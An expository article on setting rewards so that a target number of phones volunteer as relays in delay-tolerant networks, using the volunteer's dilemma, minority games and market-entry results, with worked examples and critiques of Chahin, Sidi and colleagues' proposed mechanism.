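# Setting rewards so that a target number of relays volunteer: incentive design for cooperative relaying

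## The relaying problem and the game theory it needs

In cooperative relaying, people's devices carry messages for other people. This is useful where the ordinary network fails or runs out of capacity. At a festival, for example, tens of thousands of people uploading video may leave the masts with no capacity for a text from somebody at the back to a friend near the stage. The text can still arrive if strangers' phones pick it up over a short-range radio link, store it while their owners walk about, and pass it on when one of them comes close to the friend. Operators usually handle such crowds with temporary masts, which are costly to install and remove. Chahin, Sidi and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive Mechanisms based on Minority Game in Heterogeneous DTNs*, proposed letting the crowd's own phones take some of the load.

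Free apps already work this way. Reghis (2026) reported in *La peur d'un blocage des réseaux sociaux propulse cette application gratuite* that Bitchat, a messenger that needs neither the internet nor a mobile network, climbed the French download rankings after the October protests and an outage at the operator Orange. Громова writes in *Мессенджеры без интернета*, a Russian guide to such apps, that a Bitchat message travels up to seven hops of about 100 metres each, and that the phones along the way store it for twelve hours if the recipient is out of reach. A message can therefore travel about 700 metres if the phones in between stay active. Often they don't, because smartphones restrict background activity to save battery, and a phone that does so drops out of the chain.

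A delay-tolerant network is a network of moving devices with no lasting connections, in which relays store a message and carry it until they meet its destination. A relay is any agent that can carry or forward a message for others at a cost to itself. Here, each relay is a phone together with the owner who decides what it does. A relay is active when it takes part and silent when it stays out. The source is the party that wants the message delivered and sets the reward.

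*A Survey on Human-centric Communications in Non-cooperative Wireless Relay Networks* (Jedari, Xia and Ning, 2020) explains that being an active relay uses up battery charge, storage and bandwidth, and sometimes money. To limit this, some owners switch the radio off as soon as their own download arrives, some stay on a little longer, and some relay for friends but not for strangers. Designers have responded with tit-for-tat rules, reputation scores, and credits that a relay earns by carrying messages. Chahin and colleagues chose credits, which a relay can later spend on sending its own messages.

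The number of relays a source needs depends on how likely it wants delivery to be. Suppose each active relay independently has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the destination before the message goes stale. Then k active relays deliver it with probability 1 − 0.7^k, which is 83 per cent for five relays, 97 per cent for ten and 99.9 per cent for twenty. The second ten relays use as much battery as the first ten but add less than three percentage points. A source content with 95 per cent needs nine relays, and any more would waste battery. The designer therefore wants roughly a target number, m, of the N relays in the area to volunteer. Nobody can simply appoint them, because a network without lasting connections has no dependable channel for giving orders, so the designer has to set a reward that leads about m relays to volunteer.

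### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response, so no player can gain by changing only its own action.

Suppose two phones at the festival each hold a copy of a warning that the east gate is blocked. If the warning reaches the stewards, each owner gains 10. Carrying it reduces the carrier's payoff by 5, and one carrier is enough. The table gives the first phone's payoff, then the second's.

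| | Second relay active | Second relay silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First relay active** | 5, 5 | 5, 10 |
| **First relay silent** | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

A relay does best to stay silent if the other is active, for a payoff of 10, and to be active if the other is silent, for a payoff of 5. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in which one relay is definitely active and the other is definitely silent. Each relay prefers the equilibrium in which the other is active, and nothing in the game determines which one occurs.

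The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each relay is active with some probability. Suppose the second relay is silent with probability q. The first relay gets 5 for certain by acting, and 10 × (1 − q) on average by staying silent. These payoffs are equal at q = 0.5, and the same calculation applies with the roles reversed. So if each relay is active with probability 0.5, neither can do better by changing its own strategy. An equilibrium like this one, where every relay's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, is called fully mixed. Chahin and colleagues interpret a mixed strategy as a phone being active for a fraction of the time.

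The first relay gains nothing by choosing at random, since it would do equally well by always acting or never acting. Its random choice keeps the second relay indifferent between the two. Each relay's probability of acting therefore depends on the other's cost and benefit, not its own, which has strange consequences when volunteers have unequal costs.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The two-phone game is the smallest case of the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone but volunteering is costly. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) connected the game with the diffusion of responsibility among bystanders to an emergency, who each leave it to the others to act. In the symmetric version, all N players have the same benefit U and the same cost K, with K smaller than U. A player who volunteers gets U − K whatever the others do. A player who abstains gets U if at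 least one other player volunteers, and nothing otherwise.

Let each player abstain with probability q. Indifference requires

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1)), and therefore q^(N−1) = K/U.

The chance that nobody acts is q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). When the cost K is half the benefit U, the formula gives these figures.

| Players (N) | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
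| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

As expected, each individual does less in a larger group. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a hundred people are less likely to solve the problem than two, even though any one of them could solve it alone. This follows from the indifference condition, which requires that, for each player, the chance that all the *others* abstain equals K/U, however many others there are. The chance that nobody acts is K/U multiplied by the player's own probability of abstaining, q, which approaches 1 as the group grows.

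Each player also expects a payoff of only U − K, which it could get by volunteering every time. Diekmann considered whether "superrational" players, who all adopt whichever common probability is best for the group, would do better. Ten such players at the same cost would each volunteer with probability 0.28. The chance that nobody volunteers would fall from 46 per cent to under 4, and the average payoff would rise from half of U to about 82 per cent of it. But as Diekmann pointed out, this is not an equilibrium, because any one player could expect 95 per cent of U by not volunteering while the others kept to 0.28.

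People volunteer more often than the formula predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play the game once, for a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5 or 8. At the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In a group of about a hundred, 21 per cent did, where the theory predicts less than one per cent. Every group of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer, though only four of those groups were larger than fifteen. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased, contrary to the theory. They attributed the difference to noise in people's choices. With a hundred players, even a small rate of "mistaken" volunteering makes it unlikely that nobody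 volunteers.

Volunteering also depends on motive. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) estimated that 15 to 36 per cent of subjects, depending on the cost and on public recognition, actively wanted to be the one who helped. It is doubtful how much of this goodwill carries over to relaying. Those subjects knew they were helping an unlucky member of their own group, whereas a relay's owner seldom learns whom a message helped. The phone's power-saving settings may also determine whether it relays before the owner has considered the choice.

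The bleak result about large groups also depends on each volunteer bearing the full cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyses a version in which the cost falls steeply as more people volunteer. In that version, a larger group can be more likely to get the job done if the initial cost of volunteering is low enough. Phones carrying copies of one message do not obviously share costs in this way, because each active phone drains its own battery.

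### Actions that pay only while few choose them

In the volunteer's dilemma, too few people may act. A source that wants nine relays must also worry that too many will volunteer, say thirty. The standard model of overcrowding is based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) imagines 100 people deciding separately each Thursday whether to go to the bar, where the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult one another, and they know only the attendance in past weeks.

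No forecast can be right if everyone shares it, because everyone goes to the bar when they expect a quiet night and stays home when they expect a crowd. Arthur gave each simulated customer a handful of simple forecasting rules ("the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks") and had each one follow whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, although the rules in use kept changing. Kets concludes in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that any steady state requires people to keep differing.

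Challet and Zhang simplified the story to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. With 1,001 players, the best outcome for the group is 500 winners and the worst is one. In their simulations, the number of players choosing side A fluctuated around half, and larger swings were more wasteful because fewer players won than could have.

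The equilibria of this game show why the swings are hard to remove. With 2k + 1 players, a pure equilibrium needs exactly k of them on one side, so there are twice as many pure equilibria as ways to choose k players from the whole group (Kets, 2007, *The minority game*). Eleven players have 924 pure equilibria. None stands out, and each treats some players better than others, so players who cannot talk beforehand have no way to settle on one. The only equilibrium that treats everyone alike is mixed, with each player choosing each side half the time.

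Chahin and colleagues apply the idea to relays by moving the threshold from half the population to the target number, m. A relay benefits from being active only if no more than m relays are active. In the mixed equilibrium, the number of active relays is roughly right only on average, which is less than the source would like but may be good enough. In the earlier example, exactly nine active relays deliver the message 96 per cent of the time. Thirty relays that are each active with probability 0.3 also average nine, and they deliver it 94 per cent of the time, even though only five are active on some nights and thirteen on others.

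### Two ways to pay

This kind of crowding follows from how the source pays. Under a winner-only reward, r, the source pays only the first relay that delivers. The success probability P(k), the chance that a given active relay wins when k are active, falls as k rises, so every extra active relay hurts the others. The source can instead pay every relay if any relay delivers. A shared benefit, such as the gate warning, works the same way. Each relay then benefits from the others' efforts and is tempted to free-ride by staying silent and collecting anyway.

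Under both schemes, a relay has less reason to act the more others do, but the results differ considerably. Suppose there are ten relays with a cost of 5 each, any active relay is sure to deliver, and all active relays are equally likely to be first. If the source promises 10 to every relay on delivery, this is the volunteer's dilemma from the table. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, nobody acts 46 per cent of the time, and the source pays 100 when the message arrives. If the source instead offers a single prize of 10 to the first relay to deliver, each relay is active with probability about 0.17. The chance that nobody acts falls to 16 per cent, and the source never pays more than 10.

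The prize costs the source fewer credits, but it leaves the relays worse off. Each relay's expected net gain is 5 under the shared payment and zero under the prize, because competition uses up the whole reward. An active relay that comes second also drains its battery for no pay. A prize set too high attracts more relays than the target number, so the designer has to fit it to the relays' cost and to P(m).

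### What "fair" could mean

Chahin and colleagues prefer mixed equilibria to pure ones because only some of the relays do any work in a pure equilibrium. This is fairness as equal work, where every relay is active equally often. Fairness could also mean equal pay, where every relay is offered the same reward on the same terms, or equal net payoff, where every relay is equally well off after its costs.

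Equal work and equal net payoff can conflict even when all relays are identical. With the prize of 10, there is a pure equilibrium in which two relays are always active and eight never are. Each active relay wins half the time, so it earns 5 on average and spends 5. Its net payoff is zero, the same as a silent relay's, even though the two active relays do all the work. With the shared payment, a pure equilibrium leaves the lone volunteer with 5 and the other nine relays with 10 each. Moving to the mixed equilibrium equalises both work and net payoff, but it lowers the nine to 5 and leaves the former volunteer's payoff unchanged.

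When relays have different costs, equal work and equal pay do not leave their owners equally well off. Suppose a laptop near a socket can carry a message at a cost of 2, and a phone with an old battery at a cost of 4. If each carries one message and receives 5, the laptop's owner gains 3 and the phone's owner gains 1. To make them equally well off, the source must pay the phone 2 more than the laptop, which it can do only if it can identify which is which.

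## Identical relays: the reward that activates a target number

When all relays have the same cost, the source can make everyone the same offer without finding out what kind of device each relay is. Chahin and colleagues first developed their incentive scheme for this case, then extended it to mixed devices. They presented a conference version as *Incentive mechanisms based on Minority Games in heterogeneous Delay Tolerant Networks* (2013).

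In the model, a source has a message that becomes useless after a time τ. Each of N relays decides whether to be active or silent for that whole time. An active relay uses energy at a rate g, so being active costs it c = gτ. The source offers a reward r only to the first relay that delivers the message. The destination knows which copy arrived first, but telling the other relays could take as long as the delivery did. They therefore keep carrying their copies, and every active relay bears the full cost whether or not it wins.

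The designer chooses a target delivery probability D, calculates how many active relays that requires, and then looks for a reward that makes exactly that number willing to take part.

### From a delivery target to a number of relays

The number depends on how often a single relay fails. Chahin and colleagues assume two-hop routing in their numerical work. The source gives copies to the active relays it meets, and a relay may pass its copy only to the destination. Any two devices meet at random, at an average rate λ, so λτ is the average number of times a given pair meets while the message is useful.

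A relay can fail in two ways. It may never meet the source, which has probability e^(−λτ). Or it may meet the source but not reach the destination in the time left, which has probability λτ × e^(−λτ). Adding the two gives the failure probability

Q = (1 + λτ)e^(−λτ),

a formula that Chahin and colleagues take from *Competition and cooperation between nodes in Delay Tolerant Networks* (Altman, 2009). As in the earlier example, where Q was 0.7, k independent relays deliver with probability 1 − Q^k. Setting this equal to D gives

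m = log(1 − D) / log Q,

rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose there are ten phones, each with a cost of 1, and λτ = 1, so any two devices meet once on average before the message expires. Q is then 0.736, so a lone relay delivers the message 26 per cent of the time. For a delivery target of 70 per cent, the formula gives 3.92, so the source needs four active relays, which deliver with probability 0.707.

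In a remark, Chahin and colleagues give a different formula for m, which does not follow from their delivery equation. In that equation, the superscript in Q^k is a label for relay k, because relays might have different chances of failing. The remark's formula makes sense if the label has been read as a power. The probability that m relays all fail would then be Q × Q² × … × Q^m, as if each additional relay were more reliable than the last. Three relays would then be enough for the ten-phone example, but three identical relays actually deliver only 60 per cent of the time.

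The paper's simulations also have far more active relays than delivery requires. With λτ = 3, as in the simulations, one relay delivers 80 per cent of the time and three together deliver 99 per cent, yet the equilibria have about 15 or 30 active relays out of 40. This is a fair test of whether the reward can control the number of active relays, but a source that wanted to save battery would aim for only three or four.

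The formula for Q also depends on how people move. Chahin and colleagues acknowledge that measured gaps between encounters roughly follow a power law over a long range, so very long gaps are more common than under their exponential formula. People also tend to stay in one area. Four phones whose owners spend the evening at the same food stall tend to succeed or fail together, so the fourth adds less than calculated. A designer could replace Q with a measured failure rate, but would still have to allow for this clustering.

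### The reward window

A relay cares less about whether the message arrives than about whether it will be first. With k identical relays active, the message arrives with probability 1 − Q^k, and each of them is equally likely to have brought it. The success probability is therefore

P(k) = (1 − Q^k)/k,

and an active relay's expected payoff is rP(k) − c. For the ten phones, this gives the following figures.

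| Active relays (k) | Chance of delivery | Each relay's chance of winning, P(k) | Smallest reward that keeps k active, c/P(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.229 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.201 | 4.99 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.177 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 0.784 | 0.157 | 6.37 |
| 6 | 0.841 | 0.140 | 7.13 |

Suppose for now that a silent relay pays nothing and receives nothing. Exactly m active relays form a pure equilibrium if two conditions hold. No active relay should want to drop out, so rP(m) must be at least c. No silent relay should want to join, which would make it one of m + 1, so rP(m + 1) must be at most c. Together, these conditions give a window for the reward:

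c/P(m) ≤ r ≤ c/P(m + 1).

The source must offer a reward between 5.66 and 6.37 to have four active relays. Below 3.78 no relay takes part, and above 10.49 all ten do. A reward in the four-relay range determines how many relays are active but not which ones, because each of the 210 ways to choose four relays out of ten is an equilibrium.

Chahin and colleagues write the condition as an equality, rP(m) = c, which puts the reward exactly on the window's lower edge. This is a poor choice because, at a reward of 5.66, each of the four active relays only breaks even, so any one of them could drop out at no loss. If one does, the remaining three make a small profit and the silent relays would only break even by joining, so three active relays are also an equilibrium. Delivery then falls to 60 per cent, well short of the target.

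The same problem occurs in market entry games, in which people decide separately whether to enter a market that becomes less profitable with each entrant. In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) analyse a version where entering beats staying out only if the number of entrants is below a set capacity. If the capacity is a whole number, there are equilibria with that number of entrants and with one fewer, and infinitely many in between, where one indifferent player enters with any probability. If the capacity is not a whole number, the equilibrium number of entrants is unique and anyone who deviates loses money. Duffy and Hopkins therefore set the capacity in their experiment at 2.1 instead of 2. A source can do the same by offering, say, 5.95. Four active relays then each expect to gain about 0.05, and a fifth would expect to lose about 0.07.

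An offer inside the window also tolerates some error in the source's estimate of the relays' cost. At 5.95, four relays remain the equilibrium if the true cost is up to 5 per cent higher than the estimate or 7 per cent lower. This margin shrinks as the target grows, because one more competitor makes less difference when there are already many. With a target of twenty relays and the same Q, the top of the window is only about 5 per cent above the bottom. A source that wants many relays therefore needs a more accurate estimate of their cost.

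The window would move if several sources offered the same reward, because an active relay could earn from all of them without using more energy to keep its radio on. Chahin and colleagues multiply the expected reward by the number of sources, so twenty sources could each offer about 0.30 instead of one source offering 5.95. This assumes that a phone has room for every copy, and they note that real phones may run out of space.

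Owners may also dislike risk. At a reward of 5.95, an active relay gains 4.95 with probability 0.18 and loses 1 with probability 0.82. The average gain is slightly positive, but a risk-averse owner may still refuse, and the source would then have to offer more. Serving many sources at once would make a phone's earnings steadier.

Relays might also do better by deciding later. A phone that first meets the source just before the message expires has little chance of reaching the destination in time, and should probably refuse the copy. *Performance of a fixed reward incentive scheme for two-hop DTNs* analyses relays that can make this choice, again with a fixed reward for the first to deliver and a source that must meet a delivery target. A relay's best policy is to accept the message only until a first time limit, then keep it until it meets the destination or reaches a second limit. In Chahin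 and colleagues' model, by contrast, an active relay incurs a cost for the whole period, even when it has almost no chance of winning.

Under two-hop routing, relays cannot pass copies to one another. If the network allowed this, a winner-only reward would discourage them from doing so, since each copy passed on creates a competitor. Chahin and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest additional rewards between relays to correct it.

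### What a silent relay gets

A silent relay receives nothing from the source and uses no resources, so its natural payoff is zero. Chahin and colleagues use zero when they study several classes of device, but for identical relays they consider two other payoffs, which they call zero-sum and fixed regret.

Under the zero-sum payoff, a silent relay gets the negative of what an active relay gets. This resembles the minority game, where one side wins whenever the other loses. It also explains why Chahin and colleagues set the reward at c/P(m). With three relays active at a reward of 5.66, each active relay makes a profit, so each silent relay has a negative payoff and would do better by joining and breaking even. Three active relays are therefore not an equilibrium. Under this payoff, rewards from 5.30 to 5.99 lead to exactly four active relays, and 5.66 is near the middle of that range.

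But no payment from the source could produce this payoff. At a reward of 5.66, a single active phone has an expected gain of 0.50, so the source would have to fine each of the nine silent phones 0.50. With nine phones active, each has an expected loss of 0.41, so the source would have to pay the remaining phone 0.41 for doing nothing. The source would need to know how many relays were active and collect fines from phones with their radios off, though it has no lasting connection to any of them. The zero-sum payoff could instead describe owners' regret at missing a profit and relief at avoiding a loss. But the source does not control those feelings, and there is no reason to expect them to match the active relays' payoff exactly.

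Fixed regret is easier to justify. A silent relay loses a constant amount, α, however many others are active. An active relay now has to do better than −α instead of zero, which has the same effect as reducing its cost from c to c − α. If α is 0.2, the window for four relays falls to between 4.53 and 5.10. A designer could create such a loss by making the relay software the only way to send one's own messages. A phone that opted out of relaying would then lose the service automatically, so no one would need to check which phones were silent. The problem at the lower edge remains, so Chahin and colleagues report two possible equilibrium numbers for this payoff, one relay apart.

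### When every relay mixes

The source can use the window to set the reward for four active relays, but ten phones that decide separately cannot coordinate on one of the 210 possible sets of four. If they all follow the same rule, each is active with the same probability, p. Chahin and colleagues prove that this fully mixed equilibrium is unique.

The reward that produces a given p can be found by comparing what the source pays with what the relays spend. A given relay is active and able to deliver in time with probability p(1 − Q). The message therefore arrives with probability

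D = 1 − [1 − p(1 − Q)]^N.

The source pays r whenever the message arrives, so on average it pays rD. On average the relays spend Npc between them. Silence is worth zero, so in a fully mixed equilibrium being active must also be worth zero on average. The relays' total income must therefore equal their total cost, which gives rD = Npc, or

r = Npc / (1 − [1 − p(1 − Q)]^N).

Chahin and colleagues express the equilibrium as a sum over every possible number of active relays and solve it numerically. With P(k) = (1 − Q^k)/k, the sum simplifies to this formula because C(N − 1, k − 1)/k = C(N, k)/N, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m relays from n. If delivery is almost certain, D is close to 1 and the average number of active relays, Np, is roughly r/c. This matches their simulations of forty relays, in which halving the energy cost doubled the average number of active relays from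 about 15 to about 30.

For an average of four active relays out of ten, p must be 0.4, and the formula gives a reward of about 5.95. This reward is also inside the window for the pure equilibrium, so it can lead to either exactly four active relays or ten relays that are each active 40 per cent of the time.

The mixed equilibrium performs worse. Exactly four relays are active only 25 per cent of the time, three or fewer 38 per cent, and five or more 37 per cent. The message arrives with probability 0.673, which is below the target, instead of 0.707. Having extra relays at some times does not make up for having too few at others, because a fifth relay raises the chance of delivery by 0.077, while losing the fourth lowers it by 0.105.

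To bring delivery back to 0.707, the source has to raise the reward to 6.18. Each relay is then active with probability 0.437, so 4.37 are active on average. Mixing therefore takes about 9 per cent more relay effort for the same chance of delivery. The extra effort grows with the number of relays. With a hundred relays, 4.62 must be active on average, 15 per cent more than the four that would be enough if they could coordinate. The reward rises to 6.53, which is above the pure window, so five relays would be active if they coordinated at that reward.

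When phones meet more often, each relay becomes more reliable, so fewer are needed to meet a fixed delivery target, and both p and r fall. If any two of the ten phones met twice on average instead of once, at the same cost of being active, p would fall from 0.44 to 0.19 and the reward from 6.18 to 2.75. *A Distributed Satisfactory Content Delivery Scheme for QoS Provisioning* (2016) reports the same pattern in simulations where the source searches for the lowest reward that meets its target, with relays accepting messages less often as meetings become more frequent. The network might appear to be failing if judged only by the acceptance rate, although delivery would be exactly on target.

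In the later paper *A Mixed Strategy for a Competitive Game in Delay Tolerant Networks*, Nguyen, Brun and Prabhu (2018) model relays that can also randomise when they compete for a fixed reward. The source offers messages one at a time, and a relay that meets it accepts the k-th message with probability q_k. This probability can differ between messages, whereas Chahin and colleagues' identical relays have a single p. Nguyen, Brun and Prabhu prove that the symmetric equilibrium is unique and identify when relays always accept, never accept or randomise.

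Some equilibria fall between the pure and the fully mixed. Kets and Voorneveld, in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007), show that in the minority game some players can stick to one action while the rest randomise, all with the same probability. Chahin and colleagues extend this to relays. At a reward of 5.95, for example, three phones could always be active, five always silent, and the other two each active a little under half the time. Exactly four would then be active about half the time, twice as often as when all ten randomise. *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* finds something similar in the minority game, where only the players who randomise contribute to the swings, and the equilibrium in which everyone randomises is the least efficient.

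### Whether mixing is fairer

Chahin and colleagues accept these swings for the sake of equal work. But the active relays in a pure equilibrium are not exploited, unlike the lone volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma. Under a winner-only reward, an active relay can always become silent and get zero, so in equilibrium its expected payoff is never lower than a silent relay's. At 5.95, the four active phones each have an expected gain of about 0.05 per message, and the six silent phones get nothing. The owners of the silent phones have more reason to complain, because they would gain by swapping places with an active phone but would lose money by joining as a fifth. The pure equilibrium therefore divides both the work and the access to paid work unequally, and the relays that do the work come out ahead on pay.

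The gap in pay is small, however, because an active relay's profit cannot exceed the level at which one more relay would want to join. In the example, this limits the profit to 13 per cent of the relay's cost, at the top of the window. For twenty active relays, the limit is about 5 per cent.

Mixing equalises the work over time by removing this profit. At a reward of 5.95, the four phones that would have been active lose their expected gain of 0.05, and the other six still expect zero. The source pays an average of 4.00 per message instead of 4.21, but delivers fewer messages. Mixing is fairer only if fairness means equal work, or if equal payoffs matter enough to justify making four owners worse off on average and none better off. It also gives owners no reason to install the relay software if doing so takes any effort.

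People also might not keep mixing. In Duffy and Hopkins's experiment, groups of six students chose a hundred times whether to enter a market. Staying out paid 8 dollars. Entering paid 8.20 each if two people entered and 6.20 each if three did, so in a pure equilibrium two people enter and gain slightly more than the others, much like the relays. When the students could see each other's choices, two of the three groups ended with the same two people entering and the same four staying out in all of the last ten rounds. One of these groups had settled into that pattern by round 54. Groups with less information moved the same way, but more slowly and less completely. Phones at a festival would not normally see which other phones were active, so they might sort themselves more slowly. Even so, the source cannot count on equal work just because an equilibrium with equal work exists.

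### Rotas and lotteries

If the phones can take turns, the source can share the work equally and still have an exact number of active relays. With ten phones and a target of four, a rota can repeat every five messages. Phones 1 to 4 carry the first message, 5 to 8 the second, 9, 10, 1 and 2 the third, 3 to 6 the fourth, and 7 to 10 the fifth. Each phone is active for two messages out of five.

Nobody has to enforce this rota if the reward is inside the window. At 5.95, a phone can expect to gain 0.05 by being active on its turn and to lose 0.07 by joining in out of turn. Each phone gains only 0.02 per message on average, counting those it sits out, but mixing would leave it with nothing. If the source also refuses to pay relays that act out of turn, no fifth phone has a reason to join, and the source can pay more than 6.37 if it wants to leave owners better off.

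A public lottery achieves the same thing on average. Before each message, a random signal that every phone can see picks one of the 210 sets of four. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because no phone can gain by ignoring the signal while the others follow it. A lottery shares the work less evenly than the rota over a short run, since a phone can be unlucky several times in a row, but no one has to keep track of whose turn it is.

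The arrangements compare as follows for the ten phones.

| Arrangement | Reward | Average number active | Chance of exactly four | Chance of delivery | Expected gain per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four always active | 5.95 | 4 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.05 for four phones, 0 for six |
| All mix, same reward | 5.95 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.673 | 0 for all |
| All mix, same delivery | 6.18 | 4.37 | 0.24 | 0.707 | 0 for all |
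| Rota or lottery | 5.95 | 4 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.02 for all |

The rota and the lottery look better than mixing on every count, but unlike mixing, they require every phone to have the current signal and a list of the participating phones. The signal is fairly easy to provide, since phones have clocks and could use the time of day. The list is harder to keep current, because if a phone on duty leaves the festival, only three remain active and no one knows that a place is free. Phones could do without the list if each combined the time with its own serial number to generate a private random draw, and became active when the draw was below 0.4. But those draws would be independent, so the number of active phones would vary as it does in the mixed equilibrium.

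*Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) describes a method that needs no list. Agents compete for radio channels that only one agent can use at a time. Before each round, all agents see the same random whole number, which has no meaning in itself. By trial and error, they settle on a pure equilibrium for each number, usually a different equilibrium for each. They then use the channels efficiently whichever number comes up, and the more possible numbers there are, the more evenly they share the channels.

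Adding signals makes it less likely that a phone is never active. Suppose the ten phones settled on a random set of four for each signal. With one signal, six phones would never be active. With five, any given phone would have an 8 per cent chance of being left out of every set, and with ten, less than 1 per cent. But more signals also mean more to learn, and a festival crowd may disperse before the phones have finished learning.

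People who meet often enough can also come to take turns without any signal. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, Kloosterman and Mago (2023) found that turn-taking was the dominant pattern when volunteers had equal costs. This is more encouraging for a small group of neighbours whose phones relay for one another every day than for strangers who share a field for a weekend. Riyanto and Roy (2019) ran experiments with groups of three who could not communicate. In each round, only some members had to contribute for everyone to benefit. Perfect turn-taking occurred only when all three had the same cost, and players seldom took turns when doing so would have reduced efficiency.

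## Two classes of device: how unequal costs change the reward

In a festival crowd, some phones have old batteries, some owners keep a charger in the tent, and some radios use several times as much power as others. Chahin and colleagues want their scheme to cover costs that vary with a device's technology or its owner's habits. *Mechanism Design and Algorithmics of a Minority Game Attaining Coordination in DTNs* (Sidi, Chahin and colleagues, 2012) works out the details for relays divided into classes.

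Being active has a cost of c1 for a class 1 relay and a smaller cost, c2, for a class 2 relay. The source can offer the two classes different rewards, r1 and r2, but still rewards only the first relay to deliver. A silent relay gets zero, while an active class 1 relay has an expected payoff of r1P(k) − c1, where k is the number of active relays across both classes.

Sidi and colleagues give each class its own threshold and set its reward at the cost divided by P at that threshold. If the thresholds are equal, the rewards are proportional to cost. They hope devices with large batteries will relay more and those with small batteries will save energy.

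Sidi and colleagues write that Bluetooth uses 10 to 50 times less power than WiFi, although their figures for active transfer, about 120 and 890 milliwatts, differ by a factor of only 7.4. They also assume that every relay meets other devices at the same rate, which is doubtful here because Bluetooth has a shorter range. Suppose a Bluetooth relay meets the source and the destination a third as often as a WiFi relay with λτ = 1. By the earlier formula for Q, it has a 4.5 per cent chance of delivering, compared with 26 per cent for the WiFi relay, so it uses only about a fifth less energy per delivery. If ranges differ this much, a designer should compare energy costs per delivery rather than per hour.

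### One race for both classes

The ten phones from before have the same meeting rates and the same target of four active relays, but five of them now have old batteries and a cost of 2. The other five are new and still have a cost of 1.

A phone gains from being active if its chance of winning when k phones are active, P(k), is greater than its cost-reward ratio, c/r. An old phone offered a reward of 11.90 and a new phone offered 5.95 both have a ratio of 0.168, so they face the same decision. P(4) is 0.177 and P(5) is 0.157, so four phones are willing to be active and a fifth is not.

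These rewards do not determine how many of the four are old. If an old phone drops out and a new one takes its place, there are still four active phones, and no phone would gain by changing its choice. All 210 sets of four are equilibria, and their costs differ widely.

| Old phones active | New phones active | Number of such equilibria | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 5 |
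| 2 | 2 | 100 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The source might try to get the split it wants by adjusting one reward. If it keeps the new phones' reward at 5.95 and cuts the old phones' from 11.90 to 11, the old phones' cost-to-reward ratio rises to 0.182, above the 0.177 chance of winning when four phones are active. The only pure equilibria then have four new phones and no old ones. If it raises the old phones' reward to 13, their ratio falls to 0.154. All five old phones are then active, no new phones are, and the total cost is 10. No old-phone reward between 11 and 13 reliably produces two of each.

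In a common race between any two classes, rewards can fill one class before the other, but they cannot fix a target for each class when both are to be partly active. Suppose that, with k relays active, some relay of class 1 is active and some relay of class 2 is silent. The first stays active only if c1/r1 is at most P(k), and the second stays silent only if c2/r2 is at least P(k + 1). If class 2 has the higher reward relative to its cost, c2/r2 is lower than c1/r1, so both ratios must lie between P(k + 1) and P(k). Any split of the k places that fits the class sizes is then an equilibrium. If the ratios do not both lie in that interval, no relay of class 1 is active until every relay of class 2 is.

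A uniform reward always attracts the phones with the lower cost first. At a reward of 5.95, four new phones are active and no old phones are, since an old phone would need 7.57 even if it had no competitors. To attract a single old phone, the source would have to offer everyone 14.26, because all five new phones would already be active. The six active phones would deliver 84 per cent of messages, and the source would pay an average of 12 per message to cover costs of 7. The extra 5 would go to the new phones, each of which would receive twice its cost on average.

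Berry (1992), in *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry*, studied the same problem in market entry, modelling which of up to 26 airlines fly a route between two cities. An airline's profit consists of a shared part, which falls as more airlines enter, and a fixed part of its own. Berry proved that every pure equilibrium has the same number of entrants, though not always the same ones. In one equilibrium, airlines enter in order of profitability until the next would lose money. Replacing the least profitable entrant with an airline that was left out can give another. Dividing a relay's payoff by its reward gives P(k) − c/r, which has the same form as Berry's profit. The rewards therefore determine the total number of active relays, apart from ties.

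The total also seems easier to predict in experiments. Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2002), in *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players*, had large groups repeatedly decide whether to enter a market, with entry costs that differed by type of player. The equilibrium accounted well for the total number of entrants, but less well for the differences between cost types and between players of the same type.

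Sidi and colleagues nevertheless state in their Proposition 6 that there is a unique pure equilibrium in which each class has exactly its threshold number of active relays. Their payoff formula counts the active relays of both classes, but their proof checks each class separately, using only that class's own number.

The difference matters if a source follows their rule to recruit one old phone and three new ones. The rule sets the reward at 2/P(1), or 7.57, for old phones and 1/P(3), or 4.99, for new ones. But an old phone that joins three new ones has three competitors, so its chance of winning is 0.177 instead of 0.264. Its expected reward is then 1.34, which is less than its cost of 2, so it stays out. The source gets at most three new phones, and delivery falls to 60 per cent.

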